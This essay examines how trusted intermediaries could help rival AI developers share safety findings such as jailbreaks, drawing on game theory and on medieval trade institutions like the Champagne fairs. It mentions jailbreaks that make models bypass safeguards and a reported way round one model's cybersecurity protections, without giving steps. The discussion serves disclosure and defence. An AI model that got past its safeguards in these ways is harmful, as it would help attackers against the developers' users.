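# Trusted third parties and the sharing of safety information among AI developers

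## What a third party can do when rivals will not share directly

A trusted third party is a person or body outside an exchange, such as a notary or credit bureau, that both sides rely on to make the exchange possible. Competing AI developers may need one to exchange safety-relevant information, which is anything that helps another developer prevent harm, including flaws in a model, threats against it, dangerous capabilities, incidents, and near misses. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold much of this information. They are also rivals, and each has reasons to withhold what it knows and to doubt what the others tell it.

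Suppose a security team at one frontier developer finds a jailbreak in its own model. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. A jailbreak might, for example, get attack code out of a model that was trained to refuse such requests. The team tries the same prompt on a rival's public model, and it works there too. The team could fix its own model and say nothing, but the rival's model would then stay vulnerable until somebody else found the jailbreak, possibly somebody who wants to use it. If the team tells the rival, it spends time on a competitor's product and admits that its own had the same weakness.

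A case with some of these features arose in June 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had described a way round some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, three days after the model's launch, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone until July 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from other companies, could spot the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the one exploit. If those tests are right, several companies had the problem, but only Anthropic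 had to withdraw its product. Other developers have probably concluded that putting a flaw in writing can lead to government restrictions on a model.

### What the sender fears and what the receiver doubts

The sender's most obvious worry is that rivals will copy its work. A good description of a jailbreak also describes the safeguard it defeats, which can easily reveal how the company trains its models. Training methods, like prices, costs, output and release dates, are competitively sensitive information, meaning information a rival could use to compete or collude. Some safety-relevant information is also competitively sensitive. For example, a warning that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability reveals to rivals that the model exists.

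Liability also discourages sharing, because a report to a rival is a dated record that the sender knew of a flaw, and a regulator or plaintiff might seek it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six developers already exchange such findings, says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability erode sharing. It adds that companies will hold back if talking to each other can trigger a duty to report to the authorities. The Forum's members would gain from narrow reporting duties, so this argument is partly self-serving, but the incentive seems real. Even without a lawsuit, a leak to the press could embarrass the sender.

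The sender's last fear is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust action can deter developers from working together on safety, even where the fear has no good legal basis. He cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators to say what safety coordination they would permit.

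The receiver has different problems. A rival's report may be false, either by mistake or because the rival wants to waste the receiver's time. It may be partial, including a prompt that works but omitting a variant that works better. Or it may come late, after the sender has repaired its own model and told customers about it. Acting on a report can also make the receiver's model less useful. Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also rejected harmless coding requests more often.

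Even an honest and complete report does not settle how serious a flaw is. Anthropic maintained that the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* describes the company's call for a common severity scale, to be drawn up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum later published a draft scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that raters give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Added capability carries the most weight. The Forum asked for comments by December 21 and advised against relying on version 1.0 before then.

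In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, written in the early 1980s, the American sociologist James Coleman described placing trust as a bet. A person should make the bet when the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing is greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If a false report wastes one week of a team's work and a true one saves four, the team should act whenever it thinks the chance that the report is true is above one in five. Coleman observed that this chance is usually what people know least about. A firm that hears from a rival it has every reason to suspect may well put the chance too low and ignore a sound warning.

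Two 2026 papers suggest that this information is worth sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that even independent researchers, who have no rival product to protect, lack a safe and reliable way to report one. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of these researchers work for firms that sell AI security services and disclose that the paper's agenda could enlarge their market, although information sharing is not among the recommendations they single out.

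### Four roles

An outsider can vouch for one party by telling another that it can be relied on, and the outsider loses something if that proves false. An association of developers vouches for a newcomer when it checks how the newcomer protects confidential material and then admits it to the group. The association can also penalize a member for breaking the rules by excluding it from future exchange.

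An outsider can also act as a clearing house, which receives information from members and passes it on under agreed rules. Its usefulness depends mostly on those rules. De-identification removes whatever would show which firm or person supplied a record. This helps protect the supplier from embarrassment and, to a lesser extent, liability, though members of a group of six may still guess the source. A use restriction limits what recipients may do with shared information. For example, it may let a firm use a report to repair its safeguards but not to train a better product. A reciprocity rule lets members draw from the shared pool only if they contribute to it.

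Some information is too sensitive for rivals to share in any recognisable form. A neutral third party may be able to act as custodian, holding the rivals' raw data and releasing only combined or de-identified results. For example, each developer might submit its logs of attempted attacks and learn that the use of one technique has tripled across the industry, without seeing anyone else's logs.

Finally, a certifier checks a firm or a claim against a standard and states the result. It could run a secret set of known jailbreaks against a model and report whether the model withstood them. Rivals would learn the result but very little about how the developer protects the model. Certification addresses the doubts of firms that receive safety information, but does little for firms that are afraid to share it.

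### What each role stakes

A receiver who distrusts a rival has no immediate reason to trust an unfamiliar intermediary more. For Coleman, the reasons to trust an intermediary start with what it knows and what it stands to lose. He gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros sent a telex to an Amsterdam bank, which made the money available to the shipyard within minutes, without anyone signing anything. The Amsterdam bank did not need to trust the shipowner because it trusted Hambros, which knew him.

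Coleman calls Hambros a guarantor because the bank would have lost £200,000 of its own money if the shipowner had defaulted. An adviser risks less. In another of Coleman's examples, a new farmer's hay baler breaks with rain on the way, and a neighbour persuades a second farmer, who has never met the newcomer, to bale the field. If the newcomer had turned out to be ungrateful, the neighbour would have lost only some of his reputation as a judge of people. Coleman's third type, the entrepreneur, wins the trust of several parties and combines what they contribute, as an investment bank does with investors' money or as Sam Rayburn, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, did with votes. Coleman later returned to intermediaries in trust in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990).

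He did not have AI developers in mind, and his categories fit the four roles only loosely. A body that vouches for a developer acts as an adviser if it merely recommends it, and as a guarantor if it has promised to compensate members for what the newcomer leaks. Most certifiers are advisers. Unless a law or contract makes them liable, a wrong certificate damages only their reputation and the business that depends on it. A clearing house that forwards a worthless report loses credibility with receivers, but if it reveals a sender's name it loses the senders, which is probably worse. The neutral custodian is most like the entrepreneur because its value comes from combining what many firms contribute, and a single leak could drive them all away at once.

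These stakes don't provide complete protection. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Shapiro studied the rules, entry requirements, inspectors and insurance-like arrangements that societies use to guard trust between strangers. She concluded that these safeguards create problems of their own and increase the opportunities for abuse. A custodian that holds six companies' attack logs is an attractive target for a thief.

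### A game of sharing and withholding

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows where a third party can make a difference. In every round, two developers each hold one finding that would help the other. Sharing a finding lowers the sender's payoff by 2, counting staff time, exposure and lost advantage, and raises the receiver's by 5. If both share, each gains 5 − 2 = 3. If both withhold, each gets nothing. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 5.

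In a single round, each developer withholds, because withholding leaves it better off by 2 whatever the other does. Both end with nothing, though each would have had 3 if both had shared.

Repeating the exchange can make sharing worthwhile. Let the discount factor δ be what a gain of 1 in the next round is worth today; it is low for a firm that is impatient or expects the exchange to end soon. Suppose that each firm always sees when the other has withheld, and responds by ending the exchange for good. A firm that keeps sharing then earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that withholds earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. A firm therefore does at least as well by sharing if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5, or δ is at least 2/5. This condition is not demanding for companies that expect to be in business for years.

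Now let the other firm notice withholding only with probability *p*. A firm that withholds once gets 5 and, with probability 1 − *p*, continues as though nothing had happened. Sharing holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 − *p*) × 3/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

| Discount factor δ | Lowest *p* at which sharing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 |
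| 0.99 | 0.007 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough to catch about one withheld finding in fourteen. This would be easy in ordinary trade, where a merchant who pays for good cloth and receives bad cloth knows that he was cheated and by whom. But a developer has nothing to inspect when a rival withholds a jailbreak. It must first come across the jailbreak some other way, and then find out that the rival already knew, which is recorded in the rival's internal files. So the chance of detection, *p*, could easily be below 7 percent, and neither firm can estimate it.

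Silence is also ambiguous, because a firm with nothing to report looks the same as one that is withholding. If the exchange breaks down by mistake with probability *q* in a round when both firms were honest, the required *p* rises by 5*q*/3. With δ at 0.9 and one false alarm in twenty rounds, the required *p* rises from 0.074 to about 0.157.

A third party can change either side of this inequality. It can raise *p* by keeping a record of who has broken agreements, as the judges at medieval trade fairs did, or by inspecting what members have found and comparing it with what they sent. It can also reduce what the sender loses by sharing. If de-identification and legal protection cut that loss from 2 to 1, the required *p* at δ = 0.9 falls from 0.074 to about 0.028, without anyone inspecting members' files. Developers would presumably find this much easier to accept than inspection.

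The game leaves out at least two important factors. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists "shared downside" among the conditions that favour cooperation, meaning that a bad enough failure at one company damages public trust in all of them. If the sender expects to lose more than 2 from an unrepaired jailbreak at the rival, it should report the jailbreak even in a single round, without any third party. This may be why the most serious findings are the easiest to get companies to share. Inequality between the firms makes cooperation harder. A leading developer that gives every round but receives something useful only one round in three gains 5/3 per round on average and gives up 2, so neither patience nor better detection makes sharing worthwhile.

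The third party's honesty also depends on detection. *Professionals of trust* (Lie-Panis, André and Miton) models a market in which buyers pay before they can judge quality. A supplier stays honest if its discount rate, the speed at which future income loses value for it, is no higher than the frequency of sales times the ratio of profit to cost. For an intermediary that is responsible for quality, this limit is multiplied by the number of suppliers per intermediary. With four suppliers per intermediary, and all else equal, the intermediary can be four times as impatient as a supplier and still stay honest, because one bad sale endangers more business. Because the intermediary charges a commission, suppliers are worse off using one where direct trade already worked, and better off only where direct trade would have collapsed.

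In that model, every buyer discovers the quality of what he bought, and the seller's reputation changes accordingly. This assumption is reasonable for fish, the example Lie-Panis and colleagues use, but it holds only partly for warnings. If a clearing house does not pass on a report, the intended receiver will not notice, but the sender can ask what happened to it. When a developer never sends a report, no one outside the company knows to ask about it.

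## The Champagne fairs and the model of the record-keeping judge

A third party that keeps records can sometimes get strangers to deal honestly even if it has no power to punish them. Economists' standard example is a cycle of medieval trade fairs in Champagne, now part of north-eastern France. In their model, private judges kept track of which merchants had cheated, but historians who re-examined the evidence found public courts instead, and their case is strong. The model is still useful because anyone who sets up a record-keeper for AI developers has to solve most of the same problems.

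The Champagne fairs dominated European trade from about 1180 until the 1290s. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) describes six fairs a year, each about six weeks long, which rotated among Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube. Flemish and French traders brought cloth and wool, and Italian and Provençal merchants brought spices and luxuries. Some merchants carried only samples and promised to deliver the rest later. A buyer from Genoa might discover months later, when the seller was back in Flanders, that the cloth was worse than the sample. If the two were unlikely to meet again, the seller had little future business with the buyer to lose.

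### Honest trade among strangers

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models each sale as a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game AI developers face when deciding whether to share a jailbreak. If both merchants are honest, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns α, which is more than 1, and the other loses β. If both cheat, both earn nothing, and this outcome can also represent a refusal to trade.

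Suppose first that everyone hears about every deal. Merchants can then follow the rule of cheating any partner who broke the rule in the last round and dealing honestly with everyone else. A merchant who deals honestly with an offender has broken the rule himself, so his next partner will cheat him. Nobody gains by breaking the rule if the discount factor δ is at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). Dividing the payoffs of the sharing game by 3, so that mutual sharing is worth 1, gives α = 5/3 and β = 2/3, and both fractions equal 2/5. The threshold is the same for two firms that deal only with each other, so changing partners every round doesn't make honest dealing harder to sustain if everyone hears about every deal.

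Milgrom and colleagues describe an extreme case in which honest trade collapses without news of how traders have behaved. Two endless lines of traders file past each other, no pair meets twice, and nothing a trader does can affect how future partners treat him. Everyone then cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are. The economist Michihiro Kandori had found that under other patterns of meeting, strangers stay honest without knowing anything about each other's past, but a minor disturbance is enough to end honest trade.

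### One round before the judge

Milgrom and colleagues add a judge, whom they call the law merchant. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, finds the name confusing because it also means the commercial code that such judges supposedly applied. The judge keeps a record and settles disputes but has no police. Each round goes like this:

1. Each merchant may pay a fee Q to ask whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. The judge and both merchants know who has asked.
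2. The two trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. Either may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid to ask in step 1.
4. If the merchant who appeals was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards him J. The judge always gets the facts right.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if he has to sell land or move money a long way.
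6. The judge enters any refusal permanently in the record.

In the equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues study, every merchant with a clean record asks the judge about his partner's record. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, both trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, and neither gains from the trade. A cheated merchant appeals to the judge, and the merchant who cheated him pays the judgment unless he already has another one unpaid.

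The cheat will pay only if the judgment costs him no more than the trade he would lose by refusing. Each future round is worth 1 − Q to him, and from the next round onwards these gains add up to (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The judgment must also cost him at least α − 1, his extra profit from cheating, or he could cheat, pay and still come out ahead. And it must give the victim at least C, or appealing isn't worth the trouble. Together these requirements give

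(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The victim's loss β does not appear, because he has already lost it by the time he decides whether to appeal.

Unlike a court with bailiffs, this judge cannot keep raising fines to deter more cheating, because a cheat who owes more than his future trade is worth will leave without paying. The victim then gets nothing, and other victims who expect the same will stop appealing.

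One of Milgrom and colleagues' numerical examples has α = 7, Q = 1/3, C = 3 and δ = 0.9, and half the value of any payment is lost in transfer. Future trade is worth (2/3) × 9 = 6 to the cheat. A judgment of 3 costs him 6, which equals both the value of that future trade and his gain from cheating. The judgment also just covers the victim's costs, so the conditions for honest trade are only just met.

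If merchants come to the fair about half as often, δ falls to roughly 0.8, and future trade is worth only (2/3) × 4 = 2.67. To deter cheating, the judge would still have to make a cheat pay 6, but the cheat would rather leave than pay. Honest trade therefore fails, even though the judge is just as accurate and the fees are the same.

| Change from the example | Most the cheat will pay | Least the judgment must cost him | Honest trade |
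|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | Holds |
| δ = 0.8 | 2.67 | 6 | Fails |
| δ = 0.95 | 12.67 | 6 | Holds |
| Q = 1/2 | 4.5 | 6 | Fails |
| C = 4 | 6 | 8 | Fails |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) quotes the economist Oliver Williamson's complaint that the model's creators never described which products and organisations would meet their condition. The model shows only that such a system could work, not that medieval merchants used one.

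### Why merchants pay to ask and to complain

Each merchant would rather let others do the checking. If most merchants check, cheats find nobody to trade with, and a merchant who saves the fee benefits as much as everyone else. Only his current partner would know that he had skipped the check. In equilibrium, checking also never turns up an unpaid judgment, because nobody cheats.

The merchant pays anyway because he can't appeal to the judge unless he has first asked about his partner's record, and his partner knows whether he has. If he hasn't, the partner can cheat him without risk, and will. In the example, skipping the query saves a third of a unit but loses a trade worth one unit. The merchant pays to protect himself, but his query also checks his partner's record, which protects everyone else. The fee also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes to settle.

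Damages likewise give merchants a reason to appeal. A merchant who has just been cheated has no reason to spend another 3 just to warn people he will never meet. He appeals because he expects the judgment to cover it, and the cheat pays because his next partner will ask about him. Merchants refuse to deal with a debtor out of self-interest, since someone with an unpaid judgment has no future trade to protect and will cheat whoever trusts him.

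Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so the only cost is the query fee, and each merchant earns 1 − Q per round. The system works even if appeals and the transfer of damages are expensive, as long as merchants believe that victims would appeal and cheats would pay. Almendares stresses that merchants need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, and that a cheat who pays can trade again. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any such system must incur some cost for information, though they say they cannot prove that theirs is the cheapest.

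### What keeps the judge honest

A judge whose reports can end a merchant's career has an opportunity for extortion. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, the judge can threaten to report a false debt unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. If the judge might be bluffing, the merchant can ignore him. Milgrom and colleagues analyze the harder case, in which the merchant knows the judge will carry out the threat.

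The merchant refuses because paying once would mark him as someone who pays. The judge would then demand α − Q every time, which is the most the merchant could make even by cheating, and his future at the fair would be worth nothing. If he refuses, he stays out of trade for one round and comes back with a clean record. The judge loses his fee from that deal and gets no bribe. Refusing works even if the merchant can't tell anyone else about the threat.

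Refusing is better than paying even the smallest bribe if

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

This condition is stricter than the earlier one, because a merchant who refuses loses a round of honest trade. None of the three numerical examples in Milgrom and colleagues' table satisfies it. In the example with α = 7, the right-hand side is 6.33, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 would satisfy the condition.

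Bribes from guilty merchants are a bigger problem. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat his next partner and refuse to pay again. In the same example, he would make 6.67 from that deal, while the judge would keep only part of the two merchants' combined query fees of 0.67. The victim might suspect the judge, but he could not tell whether the cheat's record had been hidden or he had never defaulted before. Milgrom and colleagues say that this kind of dishonesty appears to be the hardest to deter, and they leave it unsolved. Guha argues in *Collusion at Champagne* that their model is vulnerable to collusion and so cannot explain why the fairs survived for so long.

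### The courts that historians found

Edwards and Ogilvie deny that the fairs had private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, from village mayors up to the Jours de Troyes, which heard important cases and appeals. The counts' bailiffs judged cases involving foreign merchants, and a provost held court at each fair. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed fair-wardens. Edwards and Ogilvie say that Milgrom and colleagues wrongly describe these wardens as private judges. By the 1220s the wardens ran a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could bring complaints. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

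Merchants could also choose other public courts. A charter of 1252 allowed foreign merchants at Provins to take their disputes to the town's mayor, whose lodge stood next to the provost's. An abbey at Lagny judged all but a few reserved cases during the three days of cloth sales. A priory had jurisdiction over Provins for the first week of the autumn fair, and merchants brought it so many cases that its court usually sat until midnight on the last day. The towns depended on court fees for regular income, so they had good reason to please foreign litigants. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to be impartial.

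They also reject the idea that a single law merchant, a commercial code written by traders themselves, governed the fairs. In medieval documents, "law merchant" usually refers to rules for settling disputes quickly and proving private contracts, and these rules varied from place to place.

Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens 2015) tests the traditional story against evidence about how trade worked, and argues that merchants had little need for a special law because local governments protected their legal rights. *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004) had already argued that merchant custom might have failed without public police power behind it. Masten and Prüfer reviewed the literature and found surprisingly little documentary support for the claim that the threat of ostracism made merchants obey the courts. They add that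 ostracism may have left few traces because it worked so well. This is possible, but historians would find it very hard to confirm that a threat worked if it was never carried out.

Milgrom and colleagues' own account of the fairs fits their thesis poorly. They say that the judge might be a local official, that the local lord could appoint him, and that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. They also concede that merchants did not have to check with anyone before a deal, because the fairs controlled entry and they could assume that anyone inside was in good standing.

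The historical evidence refutes the claim that long-distance trade flourished at Champagne without public enforcement, but the theorem follows from its assumptions whether or not such a judge existed. Edwards and Ogilvie also accept that reputation probably played some part, and their explanation of why debtors paid uses half of the model. Before 1260, they suggest, a merchant who left without paying could escape the courts only by never coming back, so he paid as long as future trade at the fairs was worth more to him than the debt. This is the left-hand side of Milgrom and colleagues' inequality, with the risk of arrest in place of a boycott. After 1260 the wardens could also threaten to ban all the merchants of a town whose courts would not make a debtor pay.

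But the theorem's best-known example, the Champagne fairs, is no longer evidence that anyone ever made such a system work. People cite the fairs to show that an industry can police itself without the state, when they probably show the opposite.

The end of the fairs also suggests a way for a judge to go wrong that the model leaves out. A third party may stop being impartial without taking a bribe, if something else comes to matter more to it than the fees. The counts earned a great deal from the fairs, so they had a reason to treat all merchants alike. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. King Philip IV wanted money and was soon at war with Flanders, and his officials made Italian merchants pay large sums to keep trading. In January 1297 they arrested all the Flemish merchants at Lagny and sold their goods. The tax yield of five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320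 in 1298–9. War would have hurt trade under any system of enforcement, so the collapse doesn't settle who kept merchants honest before.

### What carries over to AI developers

The model fits best where one developer has already shared something with another that might misuse it. Suppose the members of a clearing house agree not to leak each other's findings or use them to train better products. Before sending a finding, a firm asks the record-keeper whether the recipient has an unresolved breach. If the recipient then leaks the finding, the sender can claim compensation, but only if it asked first. The record-keeper needs to record only whether each firm has an unresolved breach, which reveals almost nothing competitively sensitive. A firm that pays what it owes gets a clean record.

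Firms that plan years ahead seem to have strong incentives to deal honestly. If α = 5/3, as in the sharing game, a query costs a tenth of the value of a round of mutual sharing, and complaints cost little, then honest dealing holds whenever δ is at least 0.43. At δ = 0.9, a firm would pay up to 8.1 times the value of a round to stay in the exchange, so even a costly investigation could be worth starting.

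All of this depends on victims knowing they were cheated. A developer may notice that a rival leaked its finding, but it can't tell when a rival withholds one, so nobody complains about withholding. A record-keeper that waits for complaints can therefore punish the misuse of shared findings, but it can't make firms share them.

The assumption that the judge is never wrong is also much less plausible for AI developers. At the fairs, an expert could compare a bale of cloth with the sample. Establishing whether a rival used a finding to train its next model or discovered it independently could take months and might require access to the rival's training data. A mistaken judgment would punish an honest firm, and developers who expected such mistakes would have less reason to join.

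It also matters who writes the record. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the victim complains and the judge records the default, so a cheat cannot keep it secret. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies strangers who choose which signals about their past behaviour to disclose. Partners can't tell when signals are missing because they can't see how many deals a player has made. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, players who expect to stay around long enough almost always defect, even though such patience helps cooperation when somebody else keeps the record. The result does not apply directly to a few well-known developers, who are not anonymous strangers, but it is still a good reason not to rely on records that members compile about themselves.

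Because developers are few and know each other well, they also may not need much of a record. Even strangers can cooperate without a judge under some conditions. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that people can keep cooperating when each sees only a few of a partner's past actions towards others, even if a small fraction of the population is committed to fixed behaviour. Six developers could probably learn this much about known breaches by talking to one another. They would find it much harder to establish whether a breach took place, and a third party that could do so would be worth more than one that only keeps records.

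Exclusion is a weaker threat among developers than among merchants. A merchant loses nothing by refusing to trade with a debtor who would have cheated him, but a developer that stops sending warnings to a rival leaves the rival's users exposed, and may itself be harmed if something goes badly wrong at the rival. Members will want to keep sending the most urgent warnings, and if the rival expects this, the threat of exclusion will not deter it much. Withholding less urgent findings is probably a more credible penalty.

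Enforceable contracts could help with leaks, but they might weaken exclusion further. Masten and Prüfer find that courts and communities tend to support cooperation in different kinds of deals, so having both can be better than having either alone. But courts also make some traders willing to deal with a known cheat, because they can sue him. A developer that had broken the pool's rules might similarly find rivals willing to share with it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

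Milgrom and colleagues' model also has only one trading centre, which they count as a weakness. They point out that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with his rights intact. Similarly, an AI developer could cheat at one clearing house and remain in good standing at another if the two didn't share their records. A developer that has joined neither, perhaps because it is based in another country, has no membership to lose.

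## Merchant communities that answered for their members

A judge who only keeps records can't hurt a trader who never plans to return, but the trader's own community sometimes can, because it knows him and can punish him at home. The economist Avner Greif has described two such medieval arrangements. He argues that Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them. In much of Europe, especially in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a town's court could seize a visiting merchant's goods to recover a debt owed by another merchant from his home town. Historians disagree about whether the traders' boycott ever existed. The seizures are well documented, but how much trade depended on them is less clear.

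### Why nobody would hire a cheat

The Maghribis were Jewish traders who came from northern Africa west of Egypt and from Muslim Sicily and Spain. A merchant in Fustat, now Old Cairo, could avoid a voyage by asking another Maghribi in Palermo to sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower sale price than he had received and keep the difference.

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argues that the law gave merchants little help against dishonest agents, so they relied on what he calls a coalition. Members employed only other members as agents. News of an agent's conduct spread through their letters and social ties, and once an agent had cheated one member, none of the others would employ him.

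The victim had a reason to avoid the cheat, but the other merchants had lost nothing, and the man might have been good at his job. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, explains their refusal to hire him with a model in which a known cheat is more expensive to keep honest. An agent with a clean record risks losing many years of work for any member if he cheats, but a known cheat has only his present job to lose, so an employer must pay him more to make that job worth keeping.

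A simplified version with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Let α be what an agent gains by stealing the goods, and let δ again be the discount factor. Each year there is a chance *s* that merchant and agent part for innocent reasons, such as a death. Suppose that an honest agent then finds another employer at once, and a cheat never does. To keep an agent honest, his yearly pay must be at least

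- (1 − δ)α if he has a clean record
- [1 − δ(1 − *s*)]α if he is a known cheat.

With α = 10, δ = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, the honest agent costs 1 a year and the cheat costs 2.8. A merchant who ignored the boycott would pay nearly three times as much for the same work. He therefore joins the boycott to save money, even if nobody would punish him for breaking it.

A cheat could also use the stolen money to become a merchant himself, but under the coalition's rules, agents could then cheat him without hurting their own reputations. In the example, he would have to pay his agents about 3.5 a year to keep them honest, because an agent who robbed him would lose only that job and could go straight to another merchant.

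The boycott depends on what merchants expect of each other. If each merchant expected the others to forgive a cheat, the cheat would have as much future work to protect as anyone else. The difference in pay would then disappear, and merchants would have no reason to shun him.

### What the letters show

Almost everything historians know about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God. It also held contracts, accounts and about 1,200 more or less complete business letters from the eleventh to thirteenth centuries.

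In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reexamine the published letters that Greif used and argue that none of his examples shows a coalition at work. They find that Maghribis went into business with outsiders and made considerable use of courts. If a Jewish debtor didn't pay, Jewish court officials could hand him over to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to collect. Many traders also formed legal partnerships that specified what each had invested, how they would divide profits and losses, and when they would settle accounts.

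Greif defended his account the same year in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, subtitled "Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie". In a later version of their paper, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie repeat that no example proves that a coalition existed, but they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements.

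The lawsuits are good evidence against the claim that the law was of little use, but they don't rule out a boycott, since a merchant could sue a cheat and also warn his friends. S. D. Goitein, a leading scholar of the Geniza, wrote that this trade rested largely on trust and friendship, but also that formal partnerships usually accompanied the informal cooperation. To confirm Greif's theory, historians would need cases in which merchants who had lost nothing refused an agent because he had cheated somebody else. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right about his examples, there are none. Reputation probably kept some agents honest among people who knew each other well, but there is little reason to think it did so across the whole group. The World Bank nevertheless opened its 2002 *World Development Report* with the coalition, as a lesson for developing countries.

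### Making a whole town liable

Greif (2006) calls the second arrangement the community responsibility system in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of his book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*. Suppose a merchant from Pisa borrows money in Florence and goes home without repaying it. The lender complains to a Florentine court, which checks his claim, impounds the goods of the Pisans in Florence, and asks Pisa for compensation. If Pisa pays, the Pisans get their goods back and Pisa fines the defaulter. If it refuses, Florence keeps the goods and trade between the two cities stops for a time.

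Town courts of the period mostly served the local elite, which in trading cities meant merchants. Pisa's court had no natural sympathy for a Florentine lender, but Pisa's merchants wanted access to Florence more than they wanted a neighbour to keep a loan, so the court had a selfish reason to make the borrower repay. Greif argues that this partiality towards their own towns led courts to judge foreigners fairly.

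In his model, the defaulter's town pays if

future trade + impounded goods ≥ debt and interest + cost of the complaint + cost of both courts' inquiries,

where the left-hand side is the value of both to the town's merchants. The lender's town must also gain more from continued lending than from keeping everything it could impound, or it would seize goods on false pretexts. The defaulter's fine covers the entire right-hand side, which leaves him worse off than if he had repaid the loan.

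Collective liability also keeps merchants from defaulting when they are about to retire, which individual reputation cannot do. Suppose a merchant owes 60 and expects only 5 from future trade. On his own, he would keep the money. But if his town has 40 other merchants who each expect 20, the town stands to lose 800 and will make him pay. Both he and the lender know this before he borrows, so neither needs to know the other's past or expect to meet again.

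Two courts could also disagree honestly. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice claimed that a dead man's heirs owed her money, and she asked a Florentine court for retaliation against Pisa. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her request. Greif argues that occasional trade stoppages were unavoidable, even if everyone behaved well. If Pisa paid every claim, Florentines would invent claims, and if Florence accepted every refusal, Pisa would never pay. A stoppage had to last long enough to make lying unprofitable, and then it could end even without full compensation.

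Records show that the practice was widespread. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made between the early twelfth century and 1300, 33 mention it. By 1256, English towns with 65 percent of the urban population had charters that allowed and regulated such seizures. Even students, who had no part in these loans, asked for immunity in Bologna as early as 1155.

The records provide less evidence about whether collective liability made merchants willing to lend to strangers. Of the mayor of London's 139 surviving letters on economic matters from 1324 to 1333, 59 mention collective liability, so officials clearly took it seriously. But only about a quarter of those 59 letters concern commercial transactions, and the rest are about stolen goods or tolls.

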